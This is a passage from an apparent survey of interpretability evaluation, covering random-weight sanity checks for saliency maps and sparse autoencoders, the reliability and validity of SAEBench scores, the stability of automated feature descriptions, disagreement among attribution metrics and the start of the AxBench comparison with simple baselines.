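More reliable edits generally disrupted BERT's choice of verb more. This supports the measure, since BERT normally gets the verb right 98.6% of the time and presumably relies on the subject's number to do so. The test covers only one older model and two properties with two values each. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies versions of the same measures to Llama-3 8B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Its new method, HDMI, achieved perfect completeness and was more reliable than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on nearly all the sets of sentences tested. The exception was a set testing agreement with reflexive pronouns, where FGSM was more selective.

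## Comparisons with random controls

Suppose an attribution method highlights "Mary" in the store sentence, and highlights it just as strongly after researchers replace every weight in GPT-2 small with a random number. The random network can't do the task, so the highlighting can't show how the trained network does it. Researchers can check almost any method this way by replacing something learned, in the model or in the method, with something random and recalculating the score. If the score stays high, it isn't evidence that the method found anything in the part they replaced.

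### Randomising an image classifier

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran an early version of this check on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They tested attribution methods that produce saliency maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly mattered most.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used two tests. The first replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared each new map with the original. The second shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network could only guess on new images, so a map that explains how images relate to labels should differ from the one for a network trained on the true labels. For example, if the map for a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on shuffled diagnoses, it doesn't explain how the scan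 relates to the diagnosis.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the weights became random. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps from Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation together, also failed.

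For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the measure. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs were scrambled, so the correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost at once. Both methods multiply by the input, which leaves the shape of the image in the map regardless of the network's weights.

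Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the test because of the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing else to highlight, so the maps for a random and a trained network may both correctly show the digit. They therefore built tasks in which the network has to ignore part of the image. One used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed, as the gradient did. They accept the principle behind the test but suspect that the test is too weak to separate most methods.

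Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with a conflict between two kinds of test. They blurred parts of each image and checked whether the output changed as the map predicted, and guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient and integrated gradients. To explain why the randomisation test ranks these methods the other way round, they show that a method can pass it by being noisy. A common measure of the similarity between two maps, A and B, includes the factor

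(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is small, which counts as a good result. A method that ignored the network and drew random numbers each time would get an excellent score. The gradient maps of deep networks are fairly noisy, which helps them to pass.

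Binder and colleagues also point out that a network with randomized upper layers still has its trained lower layers. If those lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map should give the grass a low score both before and after randomization.

### SAEBench and its scores

Random controls for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually start from the scores in SAEBench. Before SAEBench, developers of new SAE designs mostly reported how well their SAEs rebuild activations from a given number of active entries. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collects eight scores to evaluate SAEs more fully, and applies them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin), a later audit of the scores' reliability, calls SAEBench the "de-facto standard".

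One common measure of reconstruction is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of |x − x̂|²) / (average of |x − x̄|²),

where x is an activation, x̂ is the SAE's version of it and x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction gets 1, and always answering with the average gets 0. Karvonen and colleagues consider good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient. An SAE with unlimited entries could store every activation as its own entry, and it would then reconstruct perfectly with one active entry at a time while explaining nothing.

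To compute the interpretability score, a language model reads texts that activate an entry and writes a description. A language model judge then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the entry. The score is the share of correct predictions.

Sparse probing tests whether a single entry follows a concept that people chose beforehand. SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks of this kind, such as recognising the language of a text or the profession in a biography. For each task, the procedure is:

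1. Run the SAE on 4,000 labelled texts and average each entry's strength over each text.
2. Find the entry whose average differs most between the "yes" texts and the "no" texts.
3. Train a small classifier that sees only this entry.
4. Measure its accuracy on 1,000 other texts.

Researchers can also keep the best two or five entries instead of one. Karvonen and colleagues ran a version that picks from the individual numbers in the activation, without an SAE. It scored 0.65 in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, lower than every SAE.

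SAEBench also includes a causal editing score based on RAVEL, the dataset of facts about cities and other entities. The score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves the other facts alone.

### Do trained SAEs beat random ones?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether high scores like these show that an SAE has learned the right features. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features with random directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time. To match the data, they gave each SAE 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones. They then looked for features whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the direction of at least one entry.

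When all the features were equally common, the TopK design, which keeps the 20 strongest entries for each activation, recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which applies the limit across the whole batch instead, recovered three of the 3,200 features, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered about as few. These last three designs still explained about 67% of the variance, which researchers might well have considered a reasonable success.

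In a more realistic version, the most common feature was active in about 1 in 16 activations and the rarest in about 1 in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

These percentages make the SAEs look somewhat worse than they were, since most of the missing features are hardly ever active. According to the formula for the firing rates, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% for about 99%. Explained variance was the same for TopK and the other designs, but if the SAEs recovered the most common features first, TopK had found the directions behind almost all firings, while the others had found those behind only about half.

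The test is also crowded, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions compared with about 34 in 768 for SynthSAEBench, so the SAEs may fail here more than they would on a language model. But TopK's 99.9% shows that recovery was possible, at least when features were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench, where TopK again did best. Matryoshka did worst, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked it first among the designs they tested there. The conflict may come partly from how the two teams measured recovery, since missed features lower only Korznikov and colleagues' measure.

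For the second study, they trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Each of the three controls restricts either the encoder, which sets the entries' strengths, or the decoder, which holds their directions:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change. The encoder trains as usual.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
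- In the frozen encoder, random directions determine which activations each entry responds to. Training sets only the threshold for activity and the decoder.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE has 73,728 entries, of which about 160 are active at once. Sparse probing uses a single entry.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
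| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On interpretability, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 and the trained SAE 0.90, though the paper's summary gives 0.87 for the controls. Korznikov and colleagues' main results compare the best control for each score with the trained SAE: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. No single control achieved all three of the control scores. TopK's success on artificial activations didn't carry over either, since its controls also came close to the trained version.

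The paper's claim that the controls "match" trained SAEs is a little strong. With three training runs per SAE, trained SAEs did significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. In layer 19 of Gemma, a trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.81 on probing and the best control scored 0.74.

The near-ties on editing outside layer 12 are also weak evidence. An edit that does nothing leaves every other fact intact, so it should score about 0.5. In layer 19 and in Llama, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and one of the Llama controls scored 0.49 despite explaining none of the variance. The layer 12 result is more informative because the trained SAE and the soft-frozen decoder both scored well above 0.5.

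Which part of the SAE is random also matters. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when entries are active, which the encoder determines, and both decoder controls train the encoder freely. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter control for these two scores, and it did worse than the decoder controls. Only about 30% of its entries scored above 0.7 on interpretability, where guessing gives 0.5. Its probing score was 0.64, close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got without an SAE. The trained SAE scored about 0.07 above that 0.65 baseline, compared with 0.22 above chance.

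The soft-frozen decoder isn't fully random either. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a direction starting close enough to a given feature to match it exactly is less than 10⁻³¹⁵, but an edit may not need an exact match. They also tried a minimum similarity to the start of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 to such a feature. The editing score then fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, so the decoder kept most of its performance with very little freedom to learn directions.

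Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE design train the three controls alongside it and report the gap between the SAE and the controls on each score. A large gap would be better evidence of learned features than a high score.

### SAEs on untrained transformers

A control can also randomize the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the models had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and others were copies from before training. In another control, they replaced each word fed to a trained model with new random numbers, so a repeated word had different numbers each time.

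They scored descriptions by marking words in a text and asking a language model whether the marked words were the ones that activate the entry. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control with random inputs scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider for small models. Reconstruction scores for the two versions were often similar too.

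A random network can produce entries that are easy to describe because it still receives real text. Each word enters as the same list of numbers every time, so an SAE can learn an entry that is active only for, say, "however", and a judge can easily check that description. Heap and colleagues also argue that structure in the input survives random layers. Suppose the input is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where z lists their strengths and the columns of D are their directions. A random layer W turns this into Wx = (WD)z, which has the same features at the same strengths in new directions. Their experiments with small random networks suggest that non-linear layers also preserve this kind of structure, or even increase it.

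They did find one clear difference. For each entry, they measured how widely its activity is spread over different words, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the activity that falls on word i. With logarithms to base 2, an entry that responds to one word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, but in random models it stayed low. The SAEs had apparently found more abstract features in the trained models, and the usual scores missed this. But entropy can't replace those scores, since the control with random inputs had high entropy too.

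### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. When there is no real effect, 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold will give about 50 "significant" results.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a worse form. To demonstrate this, the paper uses a BERT model with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of the model's activations correlate with whether a review is positive, and a probe can predict this better than chance. A standard correction would remove the correlations. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but not with a random network. For example,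 if a probe reads sentiment with 85% accuracy from a trained model and 80% from a random one, most of its success comes from the words themselves.

The proposed remedy is to run the same method on many random networks and calculate

p = (1 + r) / (1 + B),

where B is the number of random networks and r is how many of them score at least as well as the trained one. If 20 random networks all score lower, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Researchers can use other controls for other questions, such as shuffled labels or a partly trained copy of the model.

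*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this test a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can pass it. In GPT-2 small, for instance, the name mover heads and their backups could each support a different account of how the model copies a name. The paper recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits equally well and how uncertain each one is.

### What a failed control means

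If a partly random SAE scores nearly as well as a trained one, the score isn't enough to show that the trained SAE's features are real, though they may still be meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a rejection of SAEs, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from randomly initialized ones.

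SAE researchers have mostly accepted the results but disputed what they mean. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others considered Heap and colleagues' findings valid but partly a product of the automatic pipeline that writes and scores the descriptions. This is a fair defense of SAEs, but the criticism of the scores still applies, and many papers rely on such pipelines.

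Another reply is that a random network still computes something, even if it only passes on the identity of each word, and an SAE may describe that computation correctly. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. If so, an SAE's description can be accurate without revealing anything the model learned in training, which is usually what people want to know.

Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess games in which the control worked as hoped, with SAEs finding considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suspect that language gives a different result because its concepts are rare and tied to particular words, which means that much of the structure is already in the text.

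*Steering LLMs?* (2026) defends SAEs without claiming that they find the model's true features. It treats an SAE as a large set of not-yet-labelled linear probes. On this view, comparing an SAE with a random control matters less than whether its probes are useful for a task such as steering.

### Random controls for individual features

An average over a whole dictionary can hide a few very important entries, so several studies from 2026 compare particular entries with otherwise similar random ones.

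*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines how Llama-3.3-70B sometimes corrects itself while researchers are steering it. Switching off 26 entries associated with self-correction reduced the rate of self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%. When the researchers instead switched off three random sets of 26 entries that were active about as often and as strongly, the rate rose slightly, to 4.2%. The original 26 entries therefore seem to have a specific role in self-correction, though switching them off lowered the rate by only one percentage point.

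*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares steering along feature directions with steering along random directions that change the activations by the same amount. On all three models tested, the feature directions damaged performance on unrelated tasks, while the random directions did not. This is good evidence that feature directions aren't interchangeable with random ones. It is weaker evidence for the features' labels, because a label such as "coffee" gives no reason to expect damage to unrelated tasks.

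The control was harder to pass in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model*, which studies a small network that forecasts implied volatility, the size of future price swings implied by option prices. The usual tests found five groups of concepts that appeared consistently across training runs. When the researchers patched single entries, only one group had a larger effect than random entries. That group represents how an option's agreed price compares with the market price, and its effect was 4.49 times as large. Probes could read four of the other concepts from the SAE, but patching their entries changed the forecast no more than patching random ones. The network may not use those concepts, or it may spread each over several entries, which patching one entry at a time would miss.

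## How stable the scores and rankings are when measured again

In Korznikov and colleagues' probing test, the fully trained SAE scored only 0.03 above the best partly random control. The importance of that gap depends on how much the scores would change if someone reran the test. A score is reliable if measuring the same thing twice gives nearly the same number, and valid if it rises and falls with the quality it is supposed to measure. A ranking needs both, because unreliable scores can put the methods in a different order each time and invalid scores can consistently put them in the wrong one. Height, for example, is a reliable measurement but not a valid score for ranking job applicants.

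In May 2026, Chanin published an audit that tested SAEBench for both properties. It covers the probing, interpretability and causal editing scores, and two scores that measure whether researchers can remove a concept by switching off SAE entries.

### Two scores based on removing entries

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, introduced both of these scores. For spurious correlation removal (SCR), researchers bias a classifier on purpose and then try to repair it:

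1. Train a linear probe to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The probe can succeed by reading either profession or gender.
2. Find the N SAE entries most strongly associated with gender and set them to zero.
3. Test the probe on biographies in which both professions have equal numbers of men and women.

SCR = (A_after − A_before) / (A_unbiased − A_before),

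where A_before and A_after are the probe's accuracy before and after the removal, and A_unbiased is the accuracy of a probe trained without the bias. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and the unbiased probe gets 0.90, SCR is 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one probe for each of several professions. Researchers set to zero the N entries that matter most to one probe, say the one for nurses, and compare the damage:

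TPP = (accuracy lost by the nurse probe) − (average accuracy lost by the other probes).

If the nurse probe loses 0.25 and the others lose 0.05 on average, the result is 0.20. The final score averages this over the professions. A high SCR or TPP is supposed to show that the SAE keeps each concept in a few entries of its own.

SAEBench normally uses an N of 10, but nobody knows the right number. Karvonen and colleagues raised N until SAEs got significantly different scores. The scores therefore separate SAEs well, but the differences don't necessarily reflect quality.

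### Measuring one SAE five times

Chanin took an SAE with about 65,000 entries, trained on Gemma-2-2B, and ran each evaluation five times with different random seeds. The SAE never changed, so any spread in the scores is noise. From the standard deviation s of the five results, Chanin calculated how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, before the difference is significant at the usual 95% level:

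smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s.

The √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 is the value from the t-distribution when s comes from five runs.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, one entry | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing, 113 datasets, five entries | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, one entry | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
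| Probing, 5 datasets, five entries | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The causal editing score averages two scores, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the others alone. Each has a standard deviation of almost 0.02 across runs, but their average hardly changes, so they must move in opposite directions.

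Chanin also measured a smaller SAE, with about 16,000 entries, from the same layer. It averaged 0.806 on the 113 probing datasets with five entries, against 0.800 for the larger SAE, and 0.138 on TPP, against 0.094. A researcher who ran each test once and got exactly these scores couldn't say which SAE was better on either test. The probing difference of 0.006 is less than 0.008, and the TPP difference of 0.044 is well below 0.083, even though the smaller SAE's TPP score is 47% higher.

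With five runs of each SAE, the thresholds shrink. Chanin's appendix gives the new threshold as roughly 1.0 s, but the formula there gives about 1.5 s, or 0.003 for probing and 0.031 for TPP. Both differences now exceed their thresholds, and the smaller SAE scores better on both tests. Chanin recommends recalculating the thresholds for the SAEs being compared, because the noise can differ by a factor of two between SAEs.

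### Why SCR and TPP fail

SCR and TPP have problems that more runs can't fix. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them during training. Scores for reconstruction, probing, interpretability and causal editing all improved, as one would expect, but TPP scores at an N of 50 or more fell for all four SAEs. SCR scores at the usual N of 10 fell for two of them, in one case by 0.065 per billion tokens. That is a drop of about 0.09 over the period Chanin analysed, three times the smallest reliable difference.

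Karvonen and colleagues had reported that both scores rise during training. The two results may conflict less than they seem, because most of the rise in SCR in the earlier study came in the first 20 million tokens, whereas Chanin calculated the trends only from 100 million tokens onwards. The studies also used different layers. Still, a score that rises briefly and then declines for the rest of training is a poor guide to which SAE is better.

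Chanin tested validity on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, by training 35 SAEs of five designs. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the MCC, which measures how well an SAE's directions match the true ones. A correlation of 1 means the SAEs rank in the same order on both, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Score | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
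|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The SAEs had too few entries to learn the rare features, so scores on those features shouldn't track quality. But TPP tracked quality better on the rare features than on the common ones, which suggests that TPP measures something other than how well an SAE separates what it has learned.

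The case against SCR is weaker at an N of 10. Its correlation of 0.65 is similar to that of sparse probing, which ranged from 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks that involved common features. But SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This is probably because a perfect SAE has only one entry for the unwanted feature, so removing ten also removes nine others that the probe may need. Removing 500 would do far more damage, which fits the negative correlation. Chanin also reports that the correlation at an N of 10 ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 on altered versions of the synthetic data. But each version had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation among five items varies a lot by chance.

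SCR and TPP do have one advantage over probing, since their scores fall when an SAE's decoder is wrong. Chanin shuffled the decoder of an SAE so that each entry wrote the wrong direction into the activation. The probing and interpretability scores, which depend only on when entries are active, changed by 0.001 at most. SCR and TPP dropped to about zero, and causal editing dropped from 0.70 to 0.29. The decoder matters a great deal for steering, and anyone who follows Chanin's advice to abandon SCR and TPP can check it only with causal editing and plain reconstruction.

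### Telling close variants apart

Most papers that propose a new SAE design compare it with something quite similar. To imitate this, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, which differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step used. Each variant had three training runs from different random seeds. Chanin then calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the variant:

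share = V_variant / (V_variant + V_seed + V_checkpoint).

V_variant is the variance between the variants' averages, V_seed is the variance between training runs of the same variant, and V_checkpoint is the variance between checkpoints within a run. In simulations with pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

Only seven of the 34 metrics exceeded 0.20. Three are closely related measures of reconstruction, one is the proportion of entries that are ever active, one is causal editing, and two are the 113-dataset probing score with one and with five entries. For the original probing score with one entry, the variant accounted for 5% of the variation and the training seed for 71%, so a researcher who trained each variant once would mostly have measured differences between seeds.

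Nine of the 34 metrics had a different best variant for each of the three seeds. As Chanin points out, this isn't evidence against the metrics by itself. If the best variant for each seed were chosen at random, about 38% of the metrics, or 13 of the 34, would show the same pattern.

The four variants may also be about equally good, in which case a score should not separate them. Reconstruction is the most reliable measure available and separates them most clearly, but its validity is in doubt because the Matching Pursuit results on SynthSAEBench showed that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering the features.

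Enlarging the probing suite from 5 to 113 datasets made differences between SAEs easier to distinguish from noise. On the four SAEs with the long training runs, which differed more from one another, the spread between SAEs was 2.8 to 4.2 times the noise with the smaller suite and 5.4 to 6.6 times with the larger one. For reconstruction error, the spread was 14 times the noise. But the larger suite also trains its probes differently, using cross-validation to set the penalty on their weights, so the extra datasets may not explain all of the improvement.

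### Scoring descriptions automatically

Chanin found the interpretability score fairly repeatable, but that was an average over 1,000 entries, with the same texts and language models each time. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed those choices and looked at what happened to individual entries. They compared four ways in which a language model judge can test a description:

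- In simulation, it predicts how strongly the entry responds to each token. The score is the correlation with the real activations.
- In detection, it decides which passages activate the entry, much as in SAEBench.
- In fuzzing, it decides whether marked tokens are the ones that activate the entry, as in Heap and colleagues' study.
- In purity, it labels passages by how well they fit the description. The score is high if the passages that activate the entry most are the ones that fit.

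Van der Ben and colleagues varied the corpus, the random sample of texts, the model that writes the description (the explainer), and the wording of the description. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation,

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within),

where σ²_between is the variance between different entries and σ²_within is the variance of the same entry's score across conditions. An ICC of 1 means that each entry keeps its score, and a value near 0 means that the scores say almost nothing lasting about the entries. They treat anything below 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives the result for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B.

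| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Sample | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

The ten best entries by simulation on the Pile overlapped with the ten best on C4 less than chance would predict. Some disagreement between corpora is legitimate, since an entry that responds to computer code may look meaningless on Wikipedia, but that can't explain this result because the Pile and C4 are both collections of general text. Anyone who picks the top entries for steering or closer study would pick different ones with a different corpus.

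They then divided the variance in scores among its sources. Together, the corpus, sample, explainer and wording accounted for more of the variance than the SAE's architecture did, for all four scores on both models. Architecture accounted for at most 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%. For simulation on Pythia, the sample alone accounted for 59%. The differences between designs also depended on the score. Matryoshka and the standard design differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but by only 0.01 on fuzzing.

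These results still allow SAEs to be compared by their average scores, because sampling noise in individual entries largely cancels over hundreds of them. The effect of changing the corpus doesn't cancel this way. Van der Ben and colleagues describe the averages as mostly stable, and for detection on Pythia the averages ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four corpora. For simulation they ranged from 0.567 to 0.705, a spread that could easily hide or create a difference between two papers that used different texts.

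Circuits also change with the data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeats circuit discovery on random resamples of the same dataset. On average, two circuits shared 56% of the connections that appeared in at least one of them, so two circuits of equal size would have about 72% of their connections in common. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduce this variation with a new discovery method. They argue that variation from rephrased prompts has a different cause, since different prompt templates tend to activate different circuits. If so, averaging over phrasings would hide a real property of the model.

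### Attribution metrics that disagree

Disagreement between scores is an older problem in feature attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly, and the method ranked highest by one metric was often ranked last by another.

More recent results are mixed. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, applied 13 attribution methods to models that read documents such as receipts and forms, and scored them with 17 metrics. Several faithfulness metrics agreed strongly about the ranking, but two, infidelity and monotonicity, correlated with none of the others. Monotonicity can only be 0 or 1, and it was nearly always 0 because a little noise is enough to fail it. Infidelity measures how badly the attribution scores φ predict the effect of a change I to the input:

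infidelity = average of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])².

One metric gave almost the same value to every method except the two based on attention. Even on better metrics, many differences in rank weren't statistically significant.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) tested metrics on damaged explanations, and the infidelity metric failed in another way. The paper's own metric turns an explanation into one curve per feature, showing the effect of each value of that feature, and adds up the curves to predict the model's output on new data. Among explanations of the same model, its rankings correlated moderately with those of faithfulness correlation (0.45) and infidelity (0.43), and hardly at all with those of three other metrics.

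To find out which metrics to trust, they damaged the curves by adding noise or by shuffling their values, so that the effect of a high income might be attached to a low one. The table shows the fraction of comparisons in which each metric rated the intact explanation above the damaged one, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Metric | What it measures | Moderate noise | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether scores match output changes when features are replaced | 0.99 | 1.00 |
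| Selbæk and Hammer's metric | How well the explanation predicts the model | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Max-sensitivity | How much the explanation changes with the input | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Infidelity | Error in predicting output changes | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Sparseness | Concentration on few features | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Complexity | Spread over many features | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Infidelity usually rated the shuffled explanation as better. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that it mostly depends on the size of the scores, which shuffling preserves. Sparseness and complexity aren't meant to measure faithfulness, but a reader who took a better value as a sign of a better explanation would usually be wrong here. The test probably favors Selbæk and Hammer's metric somewhat, because it damages the same curves that the metric uses, but faithfulness correlation still did slightly better.

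Metrics can also disagree because they test different claims. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common criteria, infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can disagree about which of two explanations ranks higher. Sufficiency measures how well the selected words support the prediction on their own, and comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction suffers without them. Suppose a model gives the review "Superb cast, not bad at all" a 0.9 probability of being positive. It gives 0.85 to "superb" alone and 0.8 to the review without "superb", but 0.5 to "not" alone and 0.4 to the review without "not". Sufficiency then favours "superb", because keeping only that word lowers the probability by 0.05, compared with 0.4 for "not". Comprehensiveness favours "not", because removing it lowers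 the probability by 0.5, compared with 0.1 for "superb". Repeating the measurements would not settle the disagreement, because someone has to decide which question the explanation should answer.

### What researchers should report

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check before using description scores to compare SAEs. Researchers repeat the evaluation with one factor changed, by default the random sample of texts, because that is easy to do and often matters most. Van der Ben and colleagues advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the lists of top entries overlap less than twice as much as chance would predict. When the sample changes, all four scores have an ICC below 0.5 on both models.

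They also offer a checklist of what to report:

- the name, size and type of the corpus
- how many activating texts the explainer saw, and how the researchers chose them
- the number of independent samples
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

The checklist doesn't include the choice of scoring model, although van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that this choice also affects the results.

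For attribution, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree, which would also make it harder to publish only the metrics that favour a method. Saifullah and colleagues mark methods as tied when their ranks don't differ significantly. Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to state how they interpret an explanation, which comparisons test that interpretation and how they combine the results. They also want evaluators to justify these choices for the setting.

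Repeating an evaluation is fairly cheap. Chanin's five runs of the SAEBench tests on four SAEs took about 40 hours on one graphics processor and about $30 in language model fees. Repeating the training costs more. Chanin needed about 12 hours to train each of the SAEs that used 1.5 billion tokens, and trained them only once because more seeds would have been too expensive.

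## Comparisons with simple baselines on practical tasks

Researchers can also test a method on a task that people want done for its own sake, such as catching harmful requests or keeping a chatbot on topic. They can measure success at such a task without knowing what the model's activations represent. For a fair comparison, they give every method the same labelled examples and a similar amount of tuning, and they include the simplest baseline, which for a language model is often just asking it to do the task. If the baseline wins, the method may still describe the model correctly, but nobody has a reason to use it for that task.

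### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, applied this design to detecting whether a text contains a concept and to steering a model to write about it. They tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, using 500 concepts per layer. They took the concepts from descriptions of SAE entries in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, so every concept came with an entry that was supposed to represent it.

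Language models also produced the examples:

1. GPT-4o-mini answers ordinary instructions in a way that brings in the concept. These answers are the positive examples.
2. Gemma answers other instructions normally. These are the negative examples.
3. For the test set only, GPT-4o-mini also writes hard negatives, which use a related word in another sense. If the concept were rivers, a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money.

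Each method could learn from 144 examples per concept, half of them positive. The detection score is again the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5.

For steering, the model answers ten instructions at each of 14 strengths. A language model judge gives every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

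score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F).

An answer that scores 1 for the concept and 2 on the other two criteria gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A model that only repeats "bridge" therefore scores zero. Wu and colleagues used five instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and the other five to measure the result.

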